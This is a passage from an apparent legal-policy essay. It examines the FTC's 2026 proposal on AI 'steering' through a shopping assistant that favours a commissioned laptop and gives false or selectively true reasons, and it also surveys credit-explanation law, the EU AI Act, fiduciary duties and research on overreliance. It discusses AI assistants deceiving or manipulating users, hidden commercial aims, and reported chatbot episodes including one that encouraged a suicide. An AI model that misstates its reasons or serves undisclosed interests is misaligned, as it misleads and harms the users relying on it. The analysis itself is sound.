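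Critics also dispute the assumption that reducing discrimination makes a system less accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favored male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, even though this had nothing to do with their qualifications. Correcting for that would presumably make the recommendations more accurate.

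Colorado's law would hardly affect the laptop store, because it exempts advertising, marketing and low-stakes decisions. It matters more to a lender whose software turns down applicants.

### A commission as the hidden aim

The FTC's theory fits the laptop example quite well. The shopper would probably expect the assistant to look for the laptop that suited her best, but it chose one because of the sales commission, so on this theory the store has steered the output. The store's silence about the sales commission would be deceptive even if the assistant had never mentioned battery life.

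Moriarty recognizes that the theory covers hidden aims. He writes that users might reasonably expect an AI system recommending products to serve only their interests, and not those of "paid partners or advertisers". If so, a company that takes payments from such parties must disclose them clearly or stop letting them affect its recommendations.

In several ways this is a better case than the ones the FTC emphasizes. The agency admits that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw", but it can be calculated for the laptop ranking. If the store halved the weight of the commission, laptop B would win by 10.05 to 9.6, and the commission would not affect the result. The commission starts to decide the result at about 76% of its present weight. Nobody can calculate this for a slanted answer about history, because people disagree about what the answer would have been without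 the slant.

The harm is also easier to see when the hidden aim is commercial. A shopper who buys the wrong laptop has spent money on it, whereas Sayyed doubts that reading an answer whose politics you dislike counts as a substantial injury. The FTC has acted against hidden payments before, as in its case against LendEDU for selling places in rankings it called objective.

But the laptop case is weaker in one respect. The FTC infers consumers' expectations from the marketing of companies that build AI systems, and the store never promised the best possible output. Shoppers know that a store wants to sell things, so they might think of its assistant as a salesman and assume it favors whatever earns the store most. The FTC would need evidence of what people expect from a store's assistant, though a "Chosen for you" badge would help its case. A general-purpose chatbot that secretly took commissions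 would be an easier target, since its maker sells it as a tool that works for the user.

Another precedent for the silent store is a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver. FTC lawyers argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The Commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because treating pure omissions as deception would expand the concept "virtually without limits". It relied instead on unfairness and the injuries the tractors had caused. Moriarty thinks the new proposal depends on a broad implied claim much like the one the Commission rejected.

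The FTC took no position on unfairness in its new proposal, although that test can reach a silent store without any implied claim.

### Who supports the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security research group, calls the proposal "an important step" but wants it to go further. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) concerns foreign governments that publish large amounts of free material online, which AI systems then absorb and repeat. The group wants the FTC to treat undisclosed reliance on such sources as a material omission. It compares this with the agency's Endorsement Guides, which require people who recommend a product to disclose hidden connections to the seller.

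That comparison works better for the laptop store than for foreign propaganda. The store knows about its commission and chose to let it influence the recommendation. An AI developer may not know that a particular answer came largely from state media, and if it did not design the system to favor such sources, it has not steered anyone in the FTC's sense.

Other supporters like only the part about state laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits the FTC with drawing attention to the free-speech problems in state AI laws, but urges the agency to use Section 5 with restraint. Arnold & Porter expects some companies to welcome the preemption theory because it would give them an argument against a growing number of state rules.

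### Sayyed's objections

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, accepts more of the proposal than most of its critics do. He agrees that Section 5 covers AI systems, that a company's motive is irrelevant, and that fine print cannot correct a prominent false impression. He also thinks the FTC was right to leave out hallucinations. But he says the FTC has assumed several things that its 1983 statement on deception requires it to prove.

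The most important issue is the promise the FTC attributes to the whole industry. Under the usual rule, which an appeals court applied in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), the agency needs outside evidence that an advertisement implies a claim unless the claim is clear from the advertisement itself. The FTC has combined different companies' slogans into a single promise that none of them made in those words. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes its model Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". As the three advocacy groups say, those are different promises. Sayyed adds that the 90% figure may be evidence that people rely on AI answers, but not of what they think the systems are designed to do.

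The best reply is that the FTC would have to show what a particular company told its customers, and what they understood by it, in a lawsuit but not in a policy statement. That is fair, but it means the agency has not yet established that any company made an implied promise. The laptop store's explanation avoids this problem, since the assistant explicitly gives its reason as "because it has the longest battery life."

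Sayyed also regards much of the quoted marketing as puffery. He is surely right about "Meet your thinking partner", since nobody could test whether a chatbot is one. "Truth-seeking" is harder to dismiss because it describes the system's intended aim, and a company's instructions to its model could show that the description is false. The three groups recall a period when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and another when it excessively praised xAI's founder, Elon Musk. If a company deliberately caused such behavior, it could hardly defend "truth-seeking" as a harmless exaggeration.

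The FTC says that these systems "strive for" complete accuracy but do not guarantee it. Sayyed thinks this weakens the implied promise. I think it helps the FTC, because a promise to try is a promise about the system's aim. A company breaks that promise if it gives its model a different aim, but not if a model built to be accurate makes a mistake.

On materiality, Sayyed notes that the FTC promised to be especially cautious with implied claims. Caution seems especially appropriate if the steering affects only a few answers on contested topics, since someone who uses a chatbot to write spreadsheet formulas may never see those answers. The agency can reply that claims about a product's performance are presumptively material, and Sayyed concedes that consumers may plausibly care whether a system is serving an undisclosed agenda. He also argues that competition should discourage deception because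 many AI services are cheap, frequently used and easy to compare, but consumers can't tell by comparing two answers that somebody paid for one of them.

He then objects that the FTC applies its principle to only one side of politics. Its examples of improper steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but it exempts refusals to produce unprotected content without analyzing whether they deceive anyone. When an undisclosed safety rule blocks a request, the user also doesn't get what she asked for.

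A partial answer is that a refusal is usually visible, so the user knows she has not received an answer and can look elsewhere, but she cannot see that an answer has been slanted. This would not excuse a system that quietly leaves out part of an answer for safety reasons, and it does not explain why the FTC chose examples from one side. The agency could fix that by stating its rule neutrally, as Sayyed recommends, and by including hidden payments among its examples.

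Finally, Sayyed says the agency has not defined "accuracy". There is an accurate answer to what a chemical's boiling point is, but not to whether someone should leave a marriage. He would limit the policy to things someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. This would remove many of the FTC's political examples but leave process claims almost unaffected, because whether the battery life or the commission decided the ranking is a factual question, even if sometimes a difficult one.

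### The free-speech case

The ACLU argues that a company makes editorial decisions when it decides what its model should say. In its published instructions, for example, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to avoid gore and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Social media companies make similar choices when they write rules about which posts to allow, and the Supreme Court has treated those choices as expression. The ACLU says that if the FTC punishes companies for "ideological objectives", the government is adjusting the balance of private speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

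The ACLU does not think that everything an AI system does is speech. When software rejects a job applicant or a tenant, it is part of a decision that discrimination law can regulate. The ACLU also wants the FTC to keep acting against false advertising for AI products, and in 2020 it asked the agency to investigate Aon Consulting over claims about its tests for job applicants.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. Few people would call it consumer protection if a federal agency announced that readers expect the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer that the agency finds sufficient.

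The three groups also deny that there is a neutral version of a language model that developers could leave alone. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer has to train it further to make it useful, partly by having people say which answers they prefer, and somebody has to choose what to reward. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar point in the title of *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

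The groups' strongest point is probably that a company that wanted to avoid liability might have to publish a disclaimer saying it had put an ideology ahead of accuracy. Many companies would consider this false, because they would say they had made the model fairer or more careful. The groups compare such a disclaimer to a forced profession of belief.

The groups would accept other kinds of disclosure. The government might be able to require companies to publish a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. The text already exists, so publishing it would not force a company to describe its beliefs. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. For the laptop store, publishing the prompt could reveal an instruction to write "a sentence in the laptop's favor", but not the commission if that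 was only in the ranking software.

Some commenters who share the FTC's worry about conflicting state laws agree with these critics about speech. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, Purnell and Thierer (2026), writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, say that more than 1,800 AI-related laws are pending across the country. They want Congress to set a national framework, but they argue that Section 5 is not a "blank check" for policing the output of algorithms.

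In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) recalls that the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children in 1978, and Congress responded by reducing the agency's powers. He complains that the new proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that promotes free enterprise, also opposes the proposal on First Amendment grounds.

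When the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, Ferguson himself dissented and said that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. Moriarty finds this dissent hard to reconcile with the new proposal, though the complaint is not public and Ferguson may have had other reasons.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC will likely answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as commercial speech.

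### What the Supreme Court has said

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale. The First Amendment protects it less than political or artistic speech, and does not protect it at all if it is misleading. So the FTC can stop a mouthwash company from claiming that its product prevents colds, but could not stop a newspaper columnist from making the same false claim.

The boundary between commercial speech and other speech is not always obvious. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom manufacturer mailed pamphlets that contained both advertising and information about disease. The Supreme Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a particular product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them, though none of these features would have been enough alone.

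The government can also require sellers to add information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to say that these clients might still owe court costs. Under this decision, a state can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

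The Court limited *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. A company ordered to describe its values as an "ideology" could make a similar argument.

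*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expressive, and that a state may not interfere just because it thinks the result is unbalanced. The majority left open what happens when a feed responds only to a user's behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a company that lets a language model decide which posts to remove has made an expressive choice. *Moody* therefore helps AI companies, but it does not settle whether the First Amendment protects their models' answers.

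The laptop store could cite *Moody* to argue that ranking products is an editorial choice. Even if a court agreed, that would protect only the store's right to rank laptops as it likes. A magazine can choose its favorite laptop for any reason, but if it sells the top place and tells readers that its testers picked the winner, that statement is false even if the First Amendment protects the choice. The FTC could challenge the store's explanation of its ranking without making it change the order of the laptops.

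In the most recent decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), a licensed counselor challenged a Colorado law against conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the law, when applied to therapy consisting only of conversation, restricted speech because of its viewpoint, even though Colorado described the law as regulating a profession. It told the lower court to review the law more strictly. An AI company could use *Chiles* to argue that personal advice is still protected when a customer receives it in a private conversation.

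The same opinion helps the FTC act against false process claims. As Sayyed notes, the Court kept fraud among the few traditional categories of speech that the government can regulate by content without automatically facing the strictest review. So although *Chiles* makes it harder for the FTC to punish an assistant's opinions, it gives little help to a store that lies about why it recommended something.

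### Which explanations are commercial

The store's explanation for laptop A is about as commercial as a machine explanation can be. It refers to a particular product and appears where the shopper can buy it, and the store earns a commission if she does. A court that accepted the condom pamphlets as commercial speech would readily accept this explanation as commercial speech too.

A disclosure about the commission would also resemble the one in *Zauderer*, because "Sellers pay us different commissions, and these affected this recommendation" is a factual statement about the store's own business. The FTC should avoid requiring anything more accusatory, such as "We put our profits ahead of your needs". In 2015 a federal appeals court objected to a rule that made companies "publicly condemn" themselves, and requiring that statement would come close to doing the same.

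Explanations of decisions about loans, jobs and housing are also relatively easy to regulate. A lender, for example, would struggle to argue that a false reason for rejecting an applicant was an editorial choice. The ACLU regards such decisions as conduct and notes that courts have upheld the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires accuracy in reports used to make them. The FTC has used that law against RealPage and RentGrow, whose software gave landlords inaccurate information about tenants.

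A general-purpose chatbot that recommends a laptop without being paid to is closer to a magazine reviewer, because its maker earns the same subscription fee whichever laptop the user buys. If the chatbot says it prefers laptop A "because the keyboard is more comfortable", a court would probably treat this as a protected opinion. But if it says that it compared forty laptops when it compared none, it is making a factual claim about the service the user is paying for, which resembles the exaggerated claims about AI products that the FTC already challenges. No court has decided whether such a claim counts as commercial speech when it appears in an ordinary answer, though I think the FTC would have a reasonable argument that it does.

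Explanations are least commercial when they support answers about politics, history or how to live. A chatbot might say that a historical event was unjust "because it caused lasting poverty". To call this explanation deceptive, the FTC would have to decide whether it was wrong or merely one the agency disliked. The ACLU and R Street want to prevent the FTC from making that judgment.

An answer about politics is harder to classify if somebody has secretly paid for it. If a candidate's campaign pays a chatbot company to recommend her to undecided voters, and the chatbot says it chose her for her policies, the payment is a fact the company could disclose without describing anyone's ideology. But the recommendation is political speech, which gets the strongest protection, while *Zauderer* concerned commercial advertising by a lawyer about his fees. The FTC would face much less legal risk if it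 started with laptop recommendations.

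## The view that deception law is too narrow

Suppose the store's lawyers remove the word "because" and check every fact that remains. The assistant now writes, "This laptop runs for 15 hours on a charge, longer than any other in your budget." It still recommends laptop A, and the store still counts the commission in its ranking. A student who mentions long train journeys reads about the battery, a designer reads about the screen, and a nervous first-time buyer reads about the warranty. Each sentence is true and relevant to the person reading it. But the store chose the laptop before looking for a reason to give, and it would have ranked laptop B higher without the commission.

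People who think deception law is too narrow worry about explanations like these. Deception requires a false belief, but the assistant can sell all three shoppers the worse laptop without giving any of them a false belief. Each shopper only has to learn one attractive fact and stop looking. They also object that deception law favors a store that gives no reasons.

### Half-truths and silence

Deception law does cover some true statements. In *International Harvester Co* (1984), its decision about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC explained that a seller can deceive people by telling them half the truth. Advertisements for Geritol, a tonic, promised to relieve tiredness but did not mention that most tiredness is not caused by a lack of the vitamins and iron in the product. Sellers of baldness cures did not mention that most baldness is hereditary and untreatable.

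In both cases the missing fact undercut the claim. If laptop A runs for 15 hours only with its screen dimmed, the battery sentence is the same kind of half-truth. But if laptop A has poor reviews because its hinges break, leaving that out would probably not make the sentence deceptive, because a sentence about the battery creates no particular impression about the hinges. The rule stops a store from overstating a selling point, but the store can still choose which one to use.

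A store that gives no reasons for its recommendations could still be liable for deception, because silence can also convey a claim. The FTC gave the example of a new economy car with a top speed of 35 miles an hour. Buyers assume that any car can reach 55, so the seller would have to disclose the lower limit. In earlier cases, the FTC acted against publishers who sold abridged books without saying so, and against a company whose apparently new television tubes contained used parts.

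A lawyer for the FTC could try the same argument on the silent assistant. People use recommendations to help them choose, and one that puts the worse laptop first to earn a commission is arguably unfit for that purpose. But the FTC tied such claims to the "irreducible minimum" that buyers expect of a class of goods, and shoppers may not expect even that much from a store's own assistant.

Silence is a pure omission if the circumstances give it no particular meaning. In the tractor case, the Commission declined to treat pure omissions as deception. It reasoned that a seller required to correct every possible mistake would have to fill its advertisements with disclaimers, and gave the example of a shopper who wanted to know a canner's policy on trade with Chile. It also reasoned that pure omissions are often not deliberate, so it could not presume that requiring disclosure would do more good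 than harm.

Neither reason helps the laptop store much. The missing information is a single fact, which the store knows because it decided how much the commission counts. The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering already moves in this direction.

So deception law does give stores a reason not to explain their recommendations, but a weaker one than the critics suggest. A store that believes its explanations sell laptops will also not want to give them up, and the stores with the most persuasive explanations would lose the most sales.

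### Unfairness without a false statement

In the tractor case the Commission relied on unfairness rather than deception. International Harvester had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors, and according to the record, spraying fuel had burned twelve people, one of whom died. Accidents this rare did not make the tractors unfit for use. But the injuries were severe, and the company had known of the danger for seventeen years before it wrote to its customers. Its eventual campaign, which included a free fuel cap, reached about 630,000 customers and cost roughly $2.8 million, or less than $4.50 per customer.

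The company argued that farmers could have stayed safe by leaving the cap on a hot tank. The administrative judge replied that farmers could hardly avoid a danger they did not know about. The Commission upheld the finding of unfairness but issued no order, because the company had given an adequate warning by then.

The laptop store's hidden commission fits this pattern fairly well, since shoppers can't see it and the store could disclose it in one line of text. Whether shoppers could reasonably avoid the harm depends partly on how well they resist persuasion.

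Unfairness law fits the true but carefully chosen reason much less well. In unfairness cases the agency usually relies on harm that has already happened, while in deception cases it needs only a likely effect on people's choices. Suppose the store's own tests show that 40% of shoppers pick laptop A after reading a plain table of specifications, and 52% after reading a sentence tailored to them. If laptop A costs $50 more than laptop B, the tailoring makes a million shoppers spend an extra $6 million in total.

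The store would answer that many of those 120,000 people wanted a long battery life and got it. To prove an injury, the FTC would have to separate them from the people who would have been happier with laptop B, and the tests don't show which buyers are which. The store could add that the battery figure is useful information, that the full specifications are one click away, and that everybody expects a seller to mention a product's strengths. The unfairness test therefore works better against the hidden commission than against the critics' main complaint, the selective use of true reasons.

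### Rytr

The FTC's one attempt to use unfairness against persuasive text from a language model did not last. Rytr sells a writing service that had 43 uses, including "Testimonial & Review". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* (2024), alleges that a user who typed little more than "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a thrilled owner whose dog was shedding less and smelling better than ever. One subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month.

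The agency alleged that the service was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, that shoppers could not tell them from real ones and would waste money, and that the service had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled in 2024 and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, the current chairman.

In December 2025, after a change of administration, the Commission withdrew the ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that the complaint had not shown a likely injury because it never alleged that anybody published one of these reviews. They also objected that the agency had dismissed the service's benefits without evidence, even though a customer could use it to draft an honest review. They added that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

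No court ruled on either version, and the reversal was partly due to the Commission's new membership. But the evidence did have a gap, because the agency had not traced any of the thousands of very suspicious reviews of replica handbags to a shopper who lost money.

The laptop store would be easier to pursue than a company that sells persuasive assistants to stores, because the store's assistant talks to shoppers directly and the store has records of what they read and bought. The supplier is more like Rytr. The FTC accepts that a supplier can be liable if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Selling software that picks the most persuasive true reason would probably not meet either condition.

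Ferguson does not seem to want broader powers. In September 2026, he said this was not the time for new laws, and that lawmakers should consider them only if consumer protection and product liability law prove insufficient (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Some laws deal with silence by requiring a company to explain its decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific, so the lender cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her credit score was too low.

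The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. In the terms used here, this is a legal duty to give a faithful explanation, and it is decades older than large language models.

It still leaves the lender some choice. The commentary lets the lender pick the reasons from a scoring system by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and tells each rejected applicant the two factors on which she fell furthest behind.

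| | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Time at address | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 76 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost 8 points on her time at her address and 6 on her debts. Compared with all applicants, she lost 14 on her income and 10 on her time at her address. So the lender could cite her debts and leave out her income, or the reverse, and either letter would be acceptable. The lender also wouldn't have to tell her how a factor counted against her, so it could simply write "length of residence."

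Under a similar rule for recommendations, the laptop store would have to put the commission first in any list of reasons. Laptop A beat laptop B by 0.4 points, gaining 1.7 on commission and 0.2 on battery life and losing 1.5 on reviews. But the duty in credit law arises when a lender refuses credit, not when somebody recommends it. A comparison website that steers a borrower toward the loan with the highest commission has not refused her anything, so it does not owe her this statement of reasons.

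### The European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions well beyond credit. If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that a customer in this position can require the company to explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed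 the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

The word "actually" makes this a duty of faithfulness too. But the Court's suggestion, explaining how different data would have changed the result, would not reveal the laptop store's commission, which is not personal data and does not vary from one shopper to another. The store could truthfully tell a shopper that she would have seen a different laptop with a budget of $700, without mentioning the commission. An account of the principles behind the ranking would have to include it, but she probably has no right to that account, because a recommendation she is free to ignore is hard to call a decision with a significant effect on her.

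Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help a borrower whose application a bank employee rejected on the advice of software. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

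The decision must also be based on a high-risk system listed in the Act. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Systems that recommend laptops are not on the list.

It is unclear when borrowers can start using this right. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the duties of the companies that make and use them. For credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right already exists formally.

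But the amended Act generally covers high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Together these provisions seem to mean that a rejected borrower cannot rely on Article 86 until December 2027, and that a private bank could avoid it for longer by keeping its old scoring system. In the meantime, the borrower would have to rely on the GDPR.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

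The AI Act's ban on manipulation took effect much earlier, on 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The 2026 amendment left this ban unchanged and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A company can break this rule without making a false statement or intending any harm, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of its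 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's ban covers manipulation with true statements, as the critics want, but it requires significant harm, which a shopper who pays $50 too much for a laptop has not suffered. The Act also refers to harm to a group, so a regulator might try to add up many small losses, as the FTC can under the unfairness test. It is unclear from the text whether that would work.

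A bigger obstacle is that, according to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. A regulator would therefore have to go back to ordinary consumer law, including the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, to decide whether the tailored battery sentence is legitimate. The ban looks more useful when an assistant recognizes that a user is desperate for money and times its true statements about a ruinous loan accordingly.

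In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that the Act's ban on manipulation will also miss harm that builds up slowly. A therapy chatbot could worsen a user's depression over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts it will prevent this kind, because no single conversation looks like manipulation. Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help either, since there is some evidence that such labels deepen their trust.

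Krook bases this on the wording of the law and on individual cases, such as that of a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. Krook is predicting the ban's effects, not measuring them. The European Commission reviewed the prohibited practices in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to assess how the bans were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

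### Duties of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a different approach in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must put another person's interests first because that person depends on her and cannot easily check her work. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position because they invite people's trust and learn a great deal about them, while revealing little about how they use the information. He concluded that these companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He thought the duties would be lighter than a doctor's and that companies could still make money from advertising, but not by betraying their users' trust.

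A duty of loyalty addresses the selective use of true reasons more directly than the other rules do. Suppose a shopper tells the assistant that her old laptop died the night before a deadline. The assistant recommends an expensive model and truthfully says it can arrive by morning, but doesn't mention that two cheaper ones can too. Deception law might not prohibit this, but a duty of loyalty would bar the assistant from exploiting her panic. It is less clear whether Balkin's lighter version of loyalty would forbid the commission itself or only require the store to keep the commission from overriding her interests.

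In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it brought the Rytr complaint, argued against imposing a duty of loyalty to users. They wrote that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a business built on advertising cannot also be loyal to the users whose attention it sells. This objection is strong for the laptop store, which exists to sell things to the person it would have to be loyal to, but weaker for a chatbot whose users pay a subscription and whose maker advertises it as working for them.

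### Schwab's robo-adviser

Investment advisers in the United States already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires loyalty, and must disclose conflicts of interest. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, settled a case that closely resembles the laptop example. It concerned Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser (software that chooses and manages a client's investments).

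From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" aimed at optimal returns determined how much of their money the service kept in cash. The head of enforcement at the SEC said Schwab had claimed that sophisticated algorithms set the cash holdings to optimize returns, when the amount actually depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Its own analysis showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Schwab also advertised the service as having no hidden fees.

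Three Schwab companies paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. Of that, $135 million was a penalty, and the rest was profit they had to give up, with interest.

The fiduciary duty added little to this case, because a regulator with only a general ban on deception could have built much the same case from the same documents. The SEC said that Schwab had made a false process claim to its clients. The claim was material because it concerned the returns on their savings. The legal basis was also similar to deception law, since the SEC relied on the antifraud provisions of the law on investment advisers.

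If Schwab had launched the service without disclosing its interest in the cash, it would have broken the law, because an investment adviser has to give clients a brochure that describes its methods and conflicts of interest. A laptop store, by contrast, can leave out its commission and argue that this is a pure omission. An adviser must also give advice in the client's best interest, even if it has disclosed a conflict. The SEC did not need to test how far that duty goes, because it could point to misleading statements.

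### A duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell focus on what a model says rather than on its relationship with the user. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain subtle mistakes, misleading references or biased information. A single answer may do too little damage for anyone to sue over, but they fear that together such answers will degrade science, education and public debate. They found that duties of truthfulness in European law are mostly limited to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. They propose that companies providing language models have a general duty to reduce careless speech.

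Such a duty would make it easier for a regulator to act against the laptop store's original explanation. The sentence "because it has the longest battery life" was a false account of the ranking, and the regulator would not have to show that it affected anyone's purchase. The revised sentence about 15 hours of battery life is true, so the duty would cover it only if a one-sided selection of facts counts as careless. Wachter and her co-authors define the term broadly enough to allow this, but someone would then have to decide what a balanced description of laptop A includes. Deciding this may be manageable for laptops, but for an answer about history or politics it would raise the same free-speech objections as the FTC's proposal on steering.

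### The case for staying with deception

Defenders of deception law can reply that the clearest of these duties apply only in a few sectors. A lender knows fairly well what Regulation B requires, and an investment adviser knows it must disclose a conflict of interest, but neither rule protects someone shopping for a laptop.

The duties that apply everywhere are much vaguer. Gillis and colleagues found that even for lending algorithms, existing guidance leaves open what counts as a substantial injury and when people could reasonably have avoided it. These questions are relatively easy in lending because most of the losses are financial. It would be harder to say when a true sentence about a battery becomes manipulative or disloyal.

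A vague rule can also hurt shoppers. Even after the store's lawyers confirm that a laptop runs for 15 hours, they cannot check whether saying so is too persuasive. A nervous store might make its assistant recite every drawback of every laptop, producing the flood of disclaimers that the Commission feared in 1984. Or the store might have the assistant stop giving reasons, which the critics of deception law wanted to prevent.

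This is a good argument against a general ban on persuasive explanations, but a weaker one against a specific duty for shopping assistants. Congress could require a store to tell the shopper whenever a payment changed which product came first. For a ranking like the one in the example, the store could check this automatically by removing the commission and running the ranking again, so the rule would be neither vague nor expensive. The rule would be much harder to apply where a language model chooses the product.

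Even a rule like this would not protect the student, the designer or the nervous buyer if the store charged every seller the same commission and told each shopper the true fact most likely to make her buy. Only a duty of loyalty comes close to covering that practice, and human salespeople in most shops have never owed one.

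## Do explanations change what people accept?

All the views described so far assume that people act on the reasons an assistant gives them. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly with headlines, trivia and exam questions, because experimenters can mark the answers right or wrong. It is much harder to judge whether a laptop suits a particular shopper.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose people accept an assistant's answers 55% of the time when it gives no reasons and 70% of the time when it does. The reasons evidently persuade people, but a good explanation also does that when the answer is right. To tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one, an experimenter has to record separately how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation.

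In a hypothetical example, explanations raise people's acceptance of an AI assistant's right answers from 60% to 75% and of its wrong answers from 50% to 65%. People accept more answers but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The effect on their decisions depends on how reliable the assistant is. If half its answers are wrong, people judge 55% of them correctly with or without explanations. If only a tenth are wrong, explanations raise that share from 59% to 71%, because accepting an answer is usually the correct decision.

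The FTC would also need to know how explanations change people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers. A company defending its explanations will point to the right answers that customers now accept, which count as a benefit under the unfairness test, and the agency will point to the wrong ones. The comparison with no explanation matters because people accept many wrong answers even without one.

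Asking people how much they trust an assistant doesn't measure how often they accept its recommendations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) separates trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, which is what people do, and the two can diverge. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved people's understanding and trust, which partly accounted for an increase in overreliance. So evidence that shoppers like a store's explanations doesn't show that the explanations help them. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of trust, likewise doesn't show whether explanations change what people accept.

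In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more of a system's answers whether or not the answers were correct, according to *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024). Researchers had hoped that explanations would help a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Pafla and colleagues also describe a review that searched hundreds of studies, found only nine with a suitable design, and concluded that explanations did not significantly improve on showing people the AI's answer alone. In their own experiment with 136 people, they found no significant difference in performance between several kinds of explanation and no explanation.

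### A false label and a false reason

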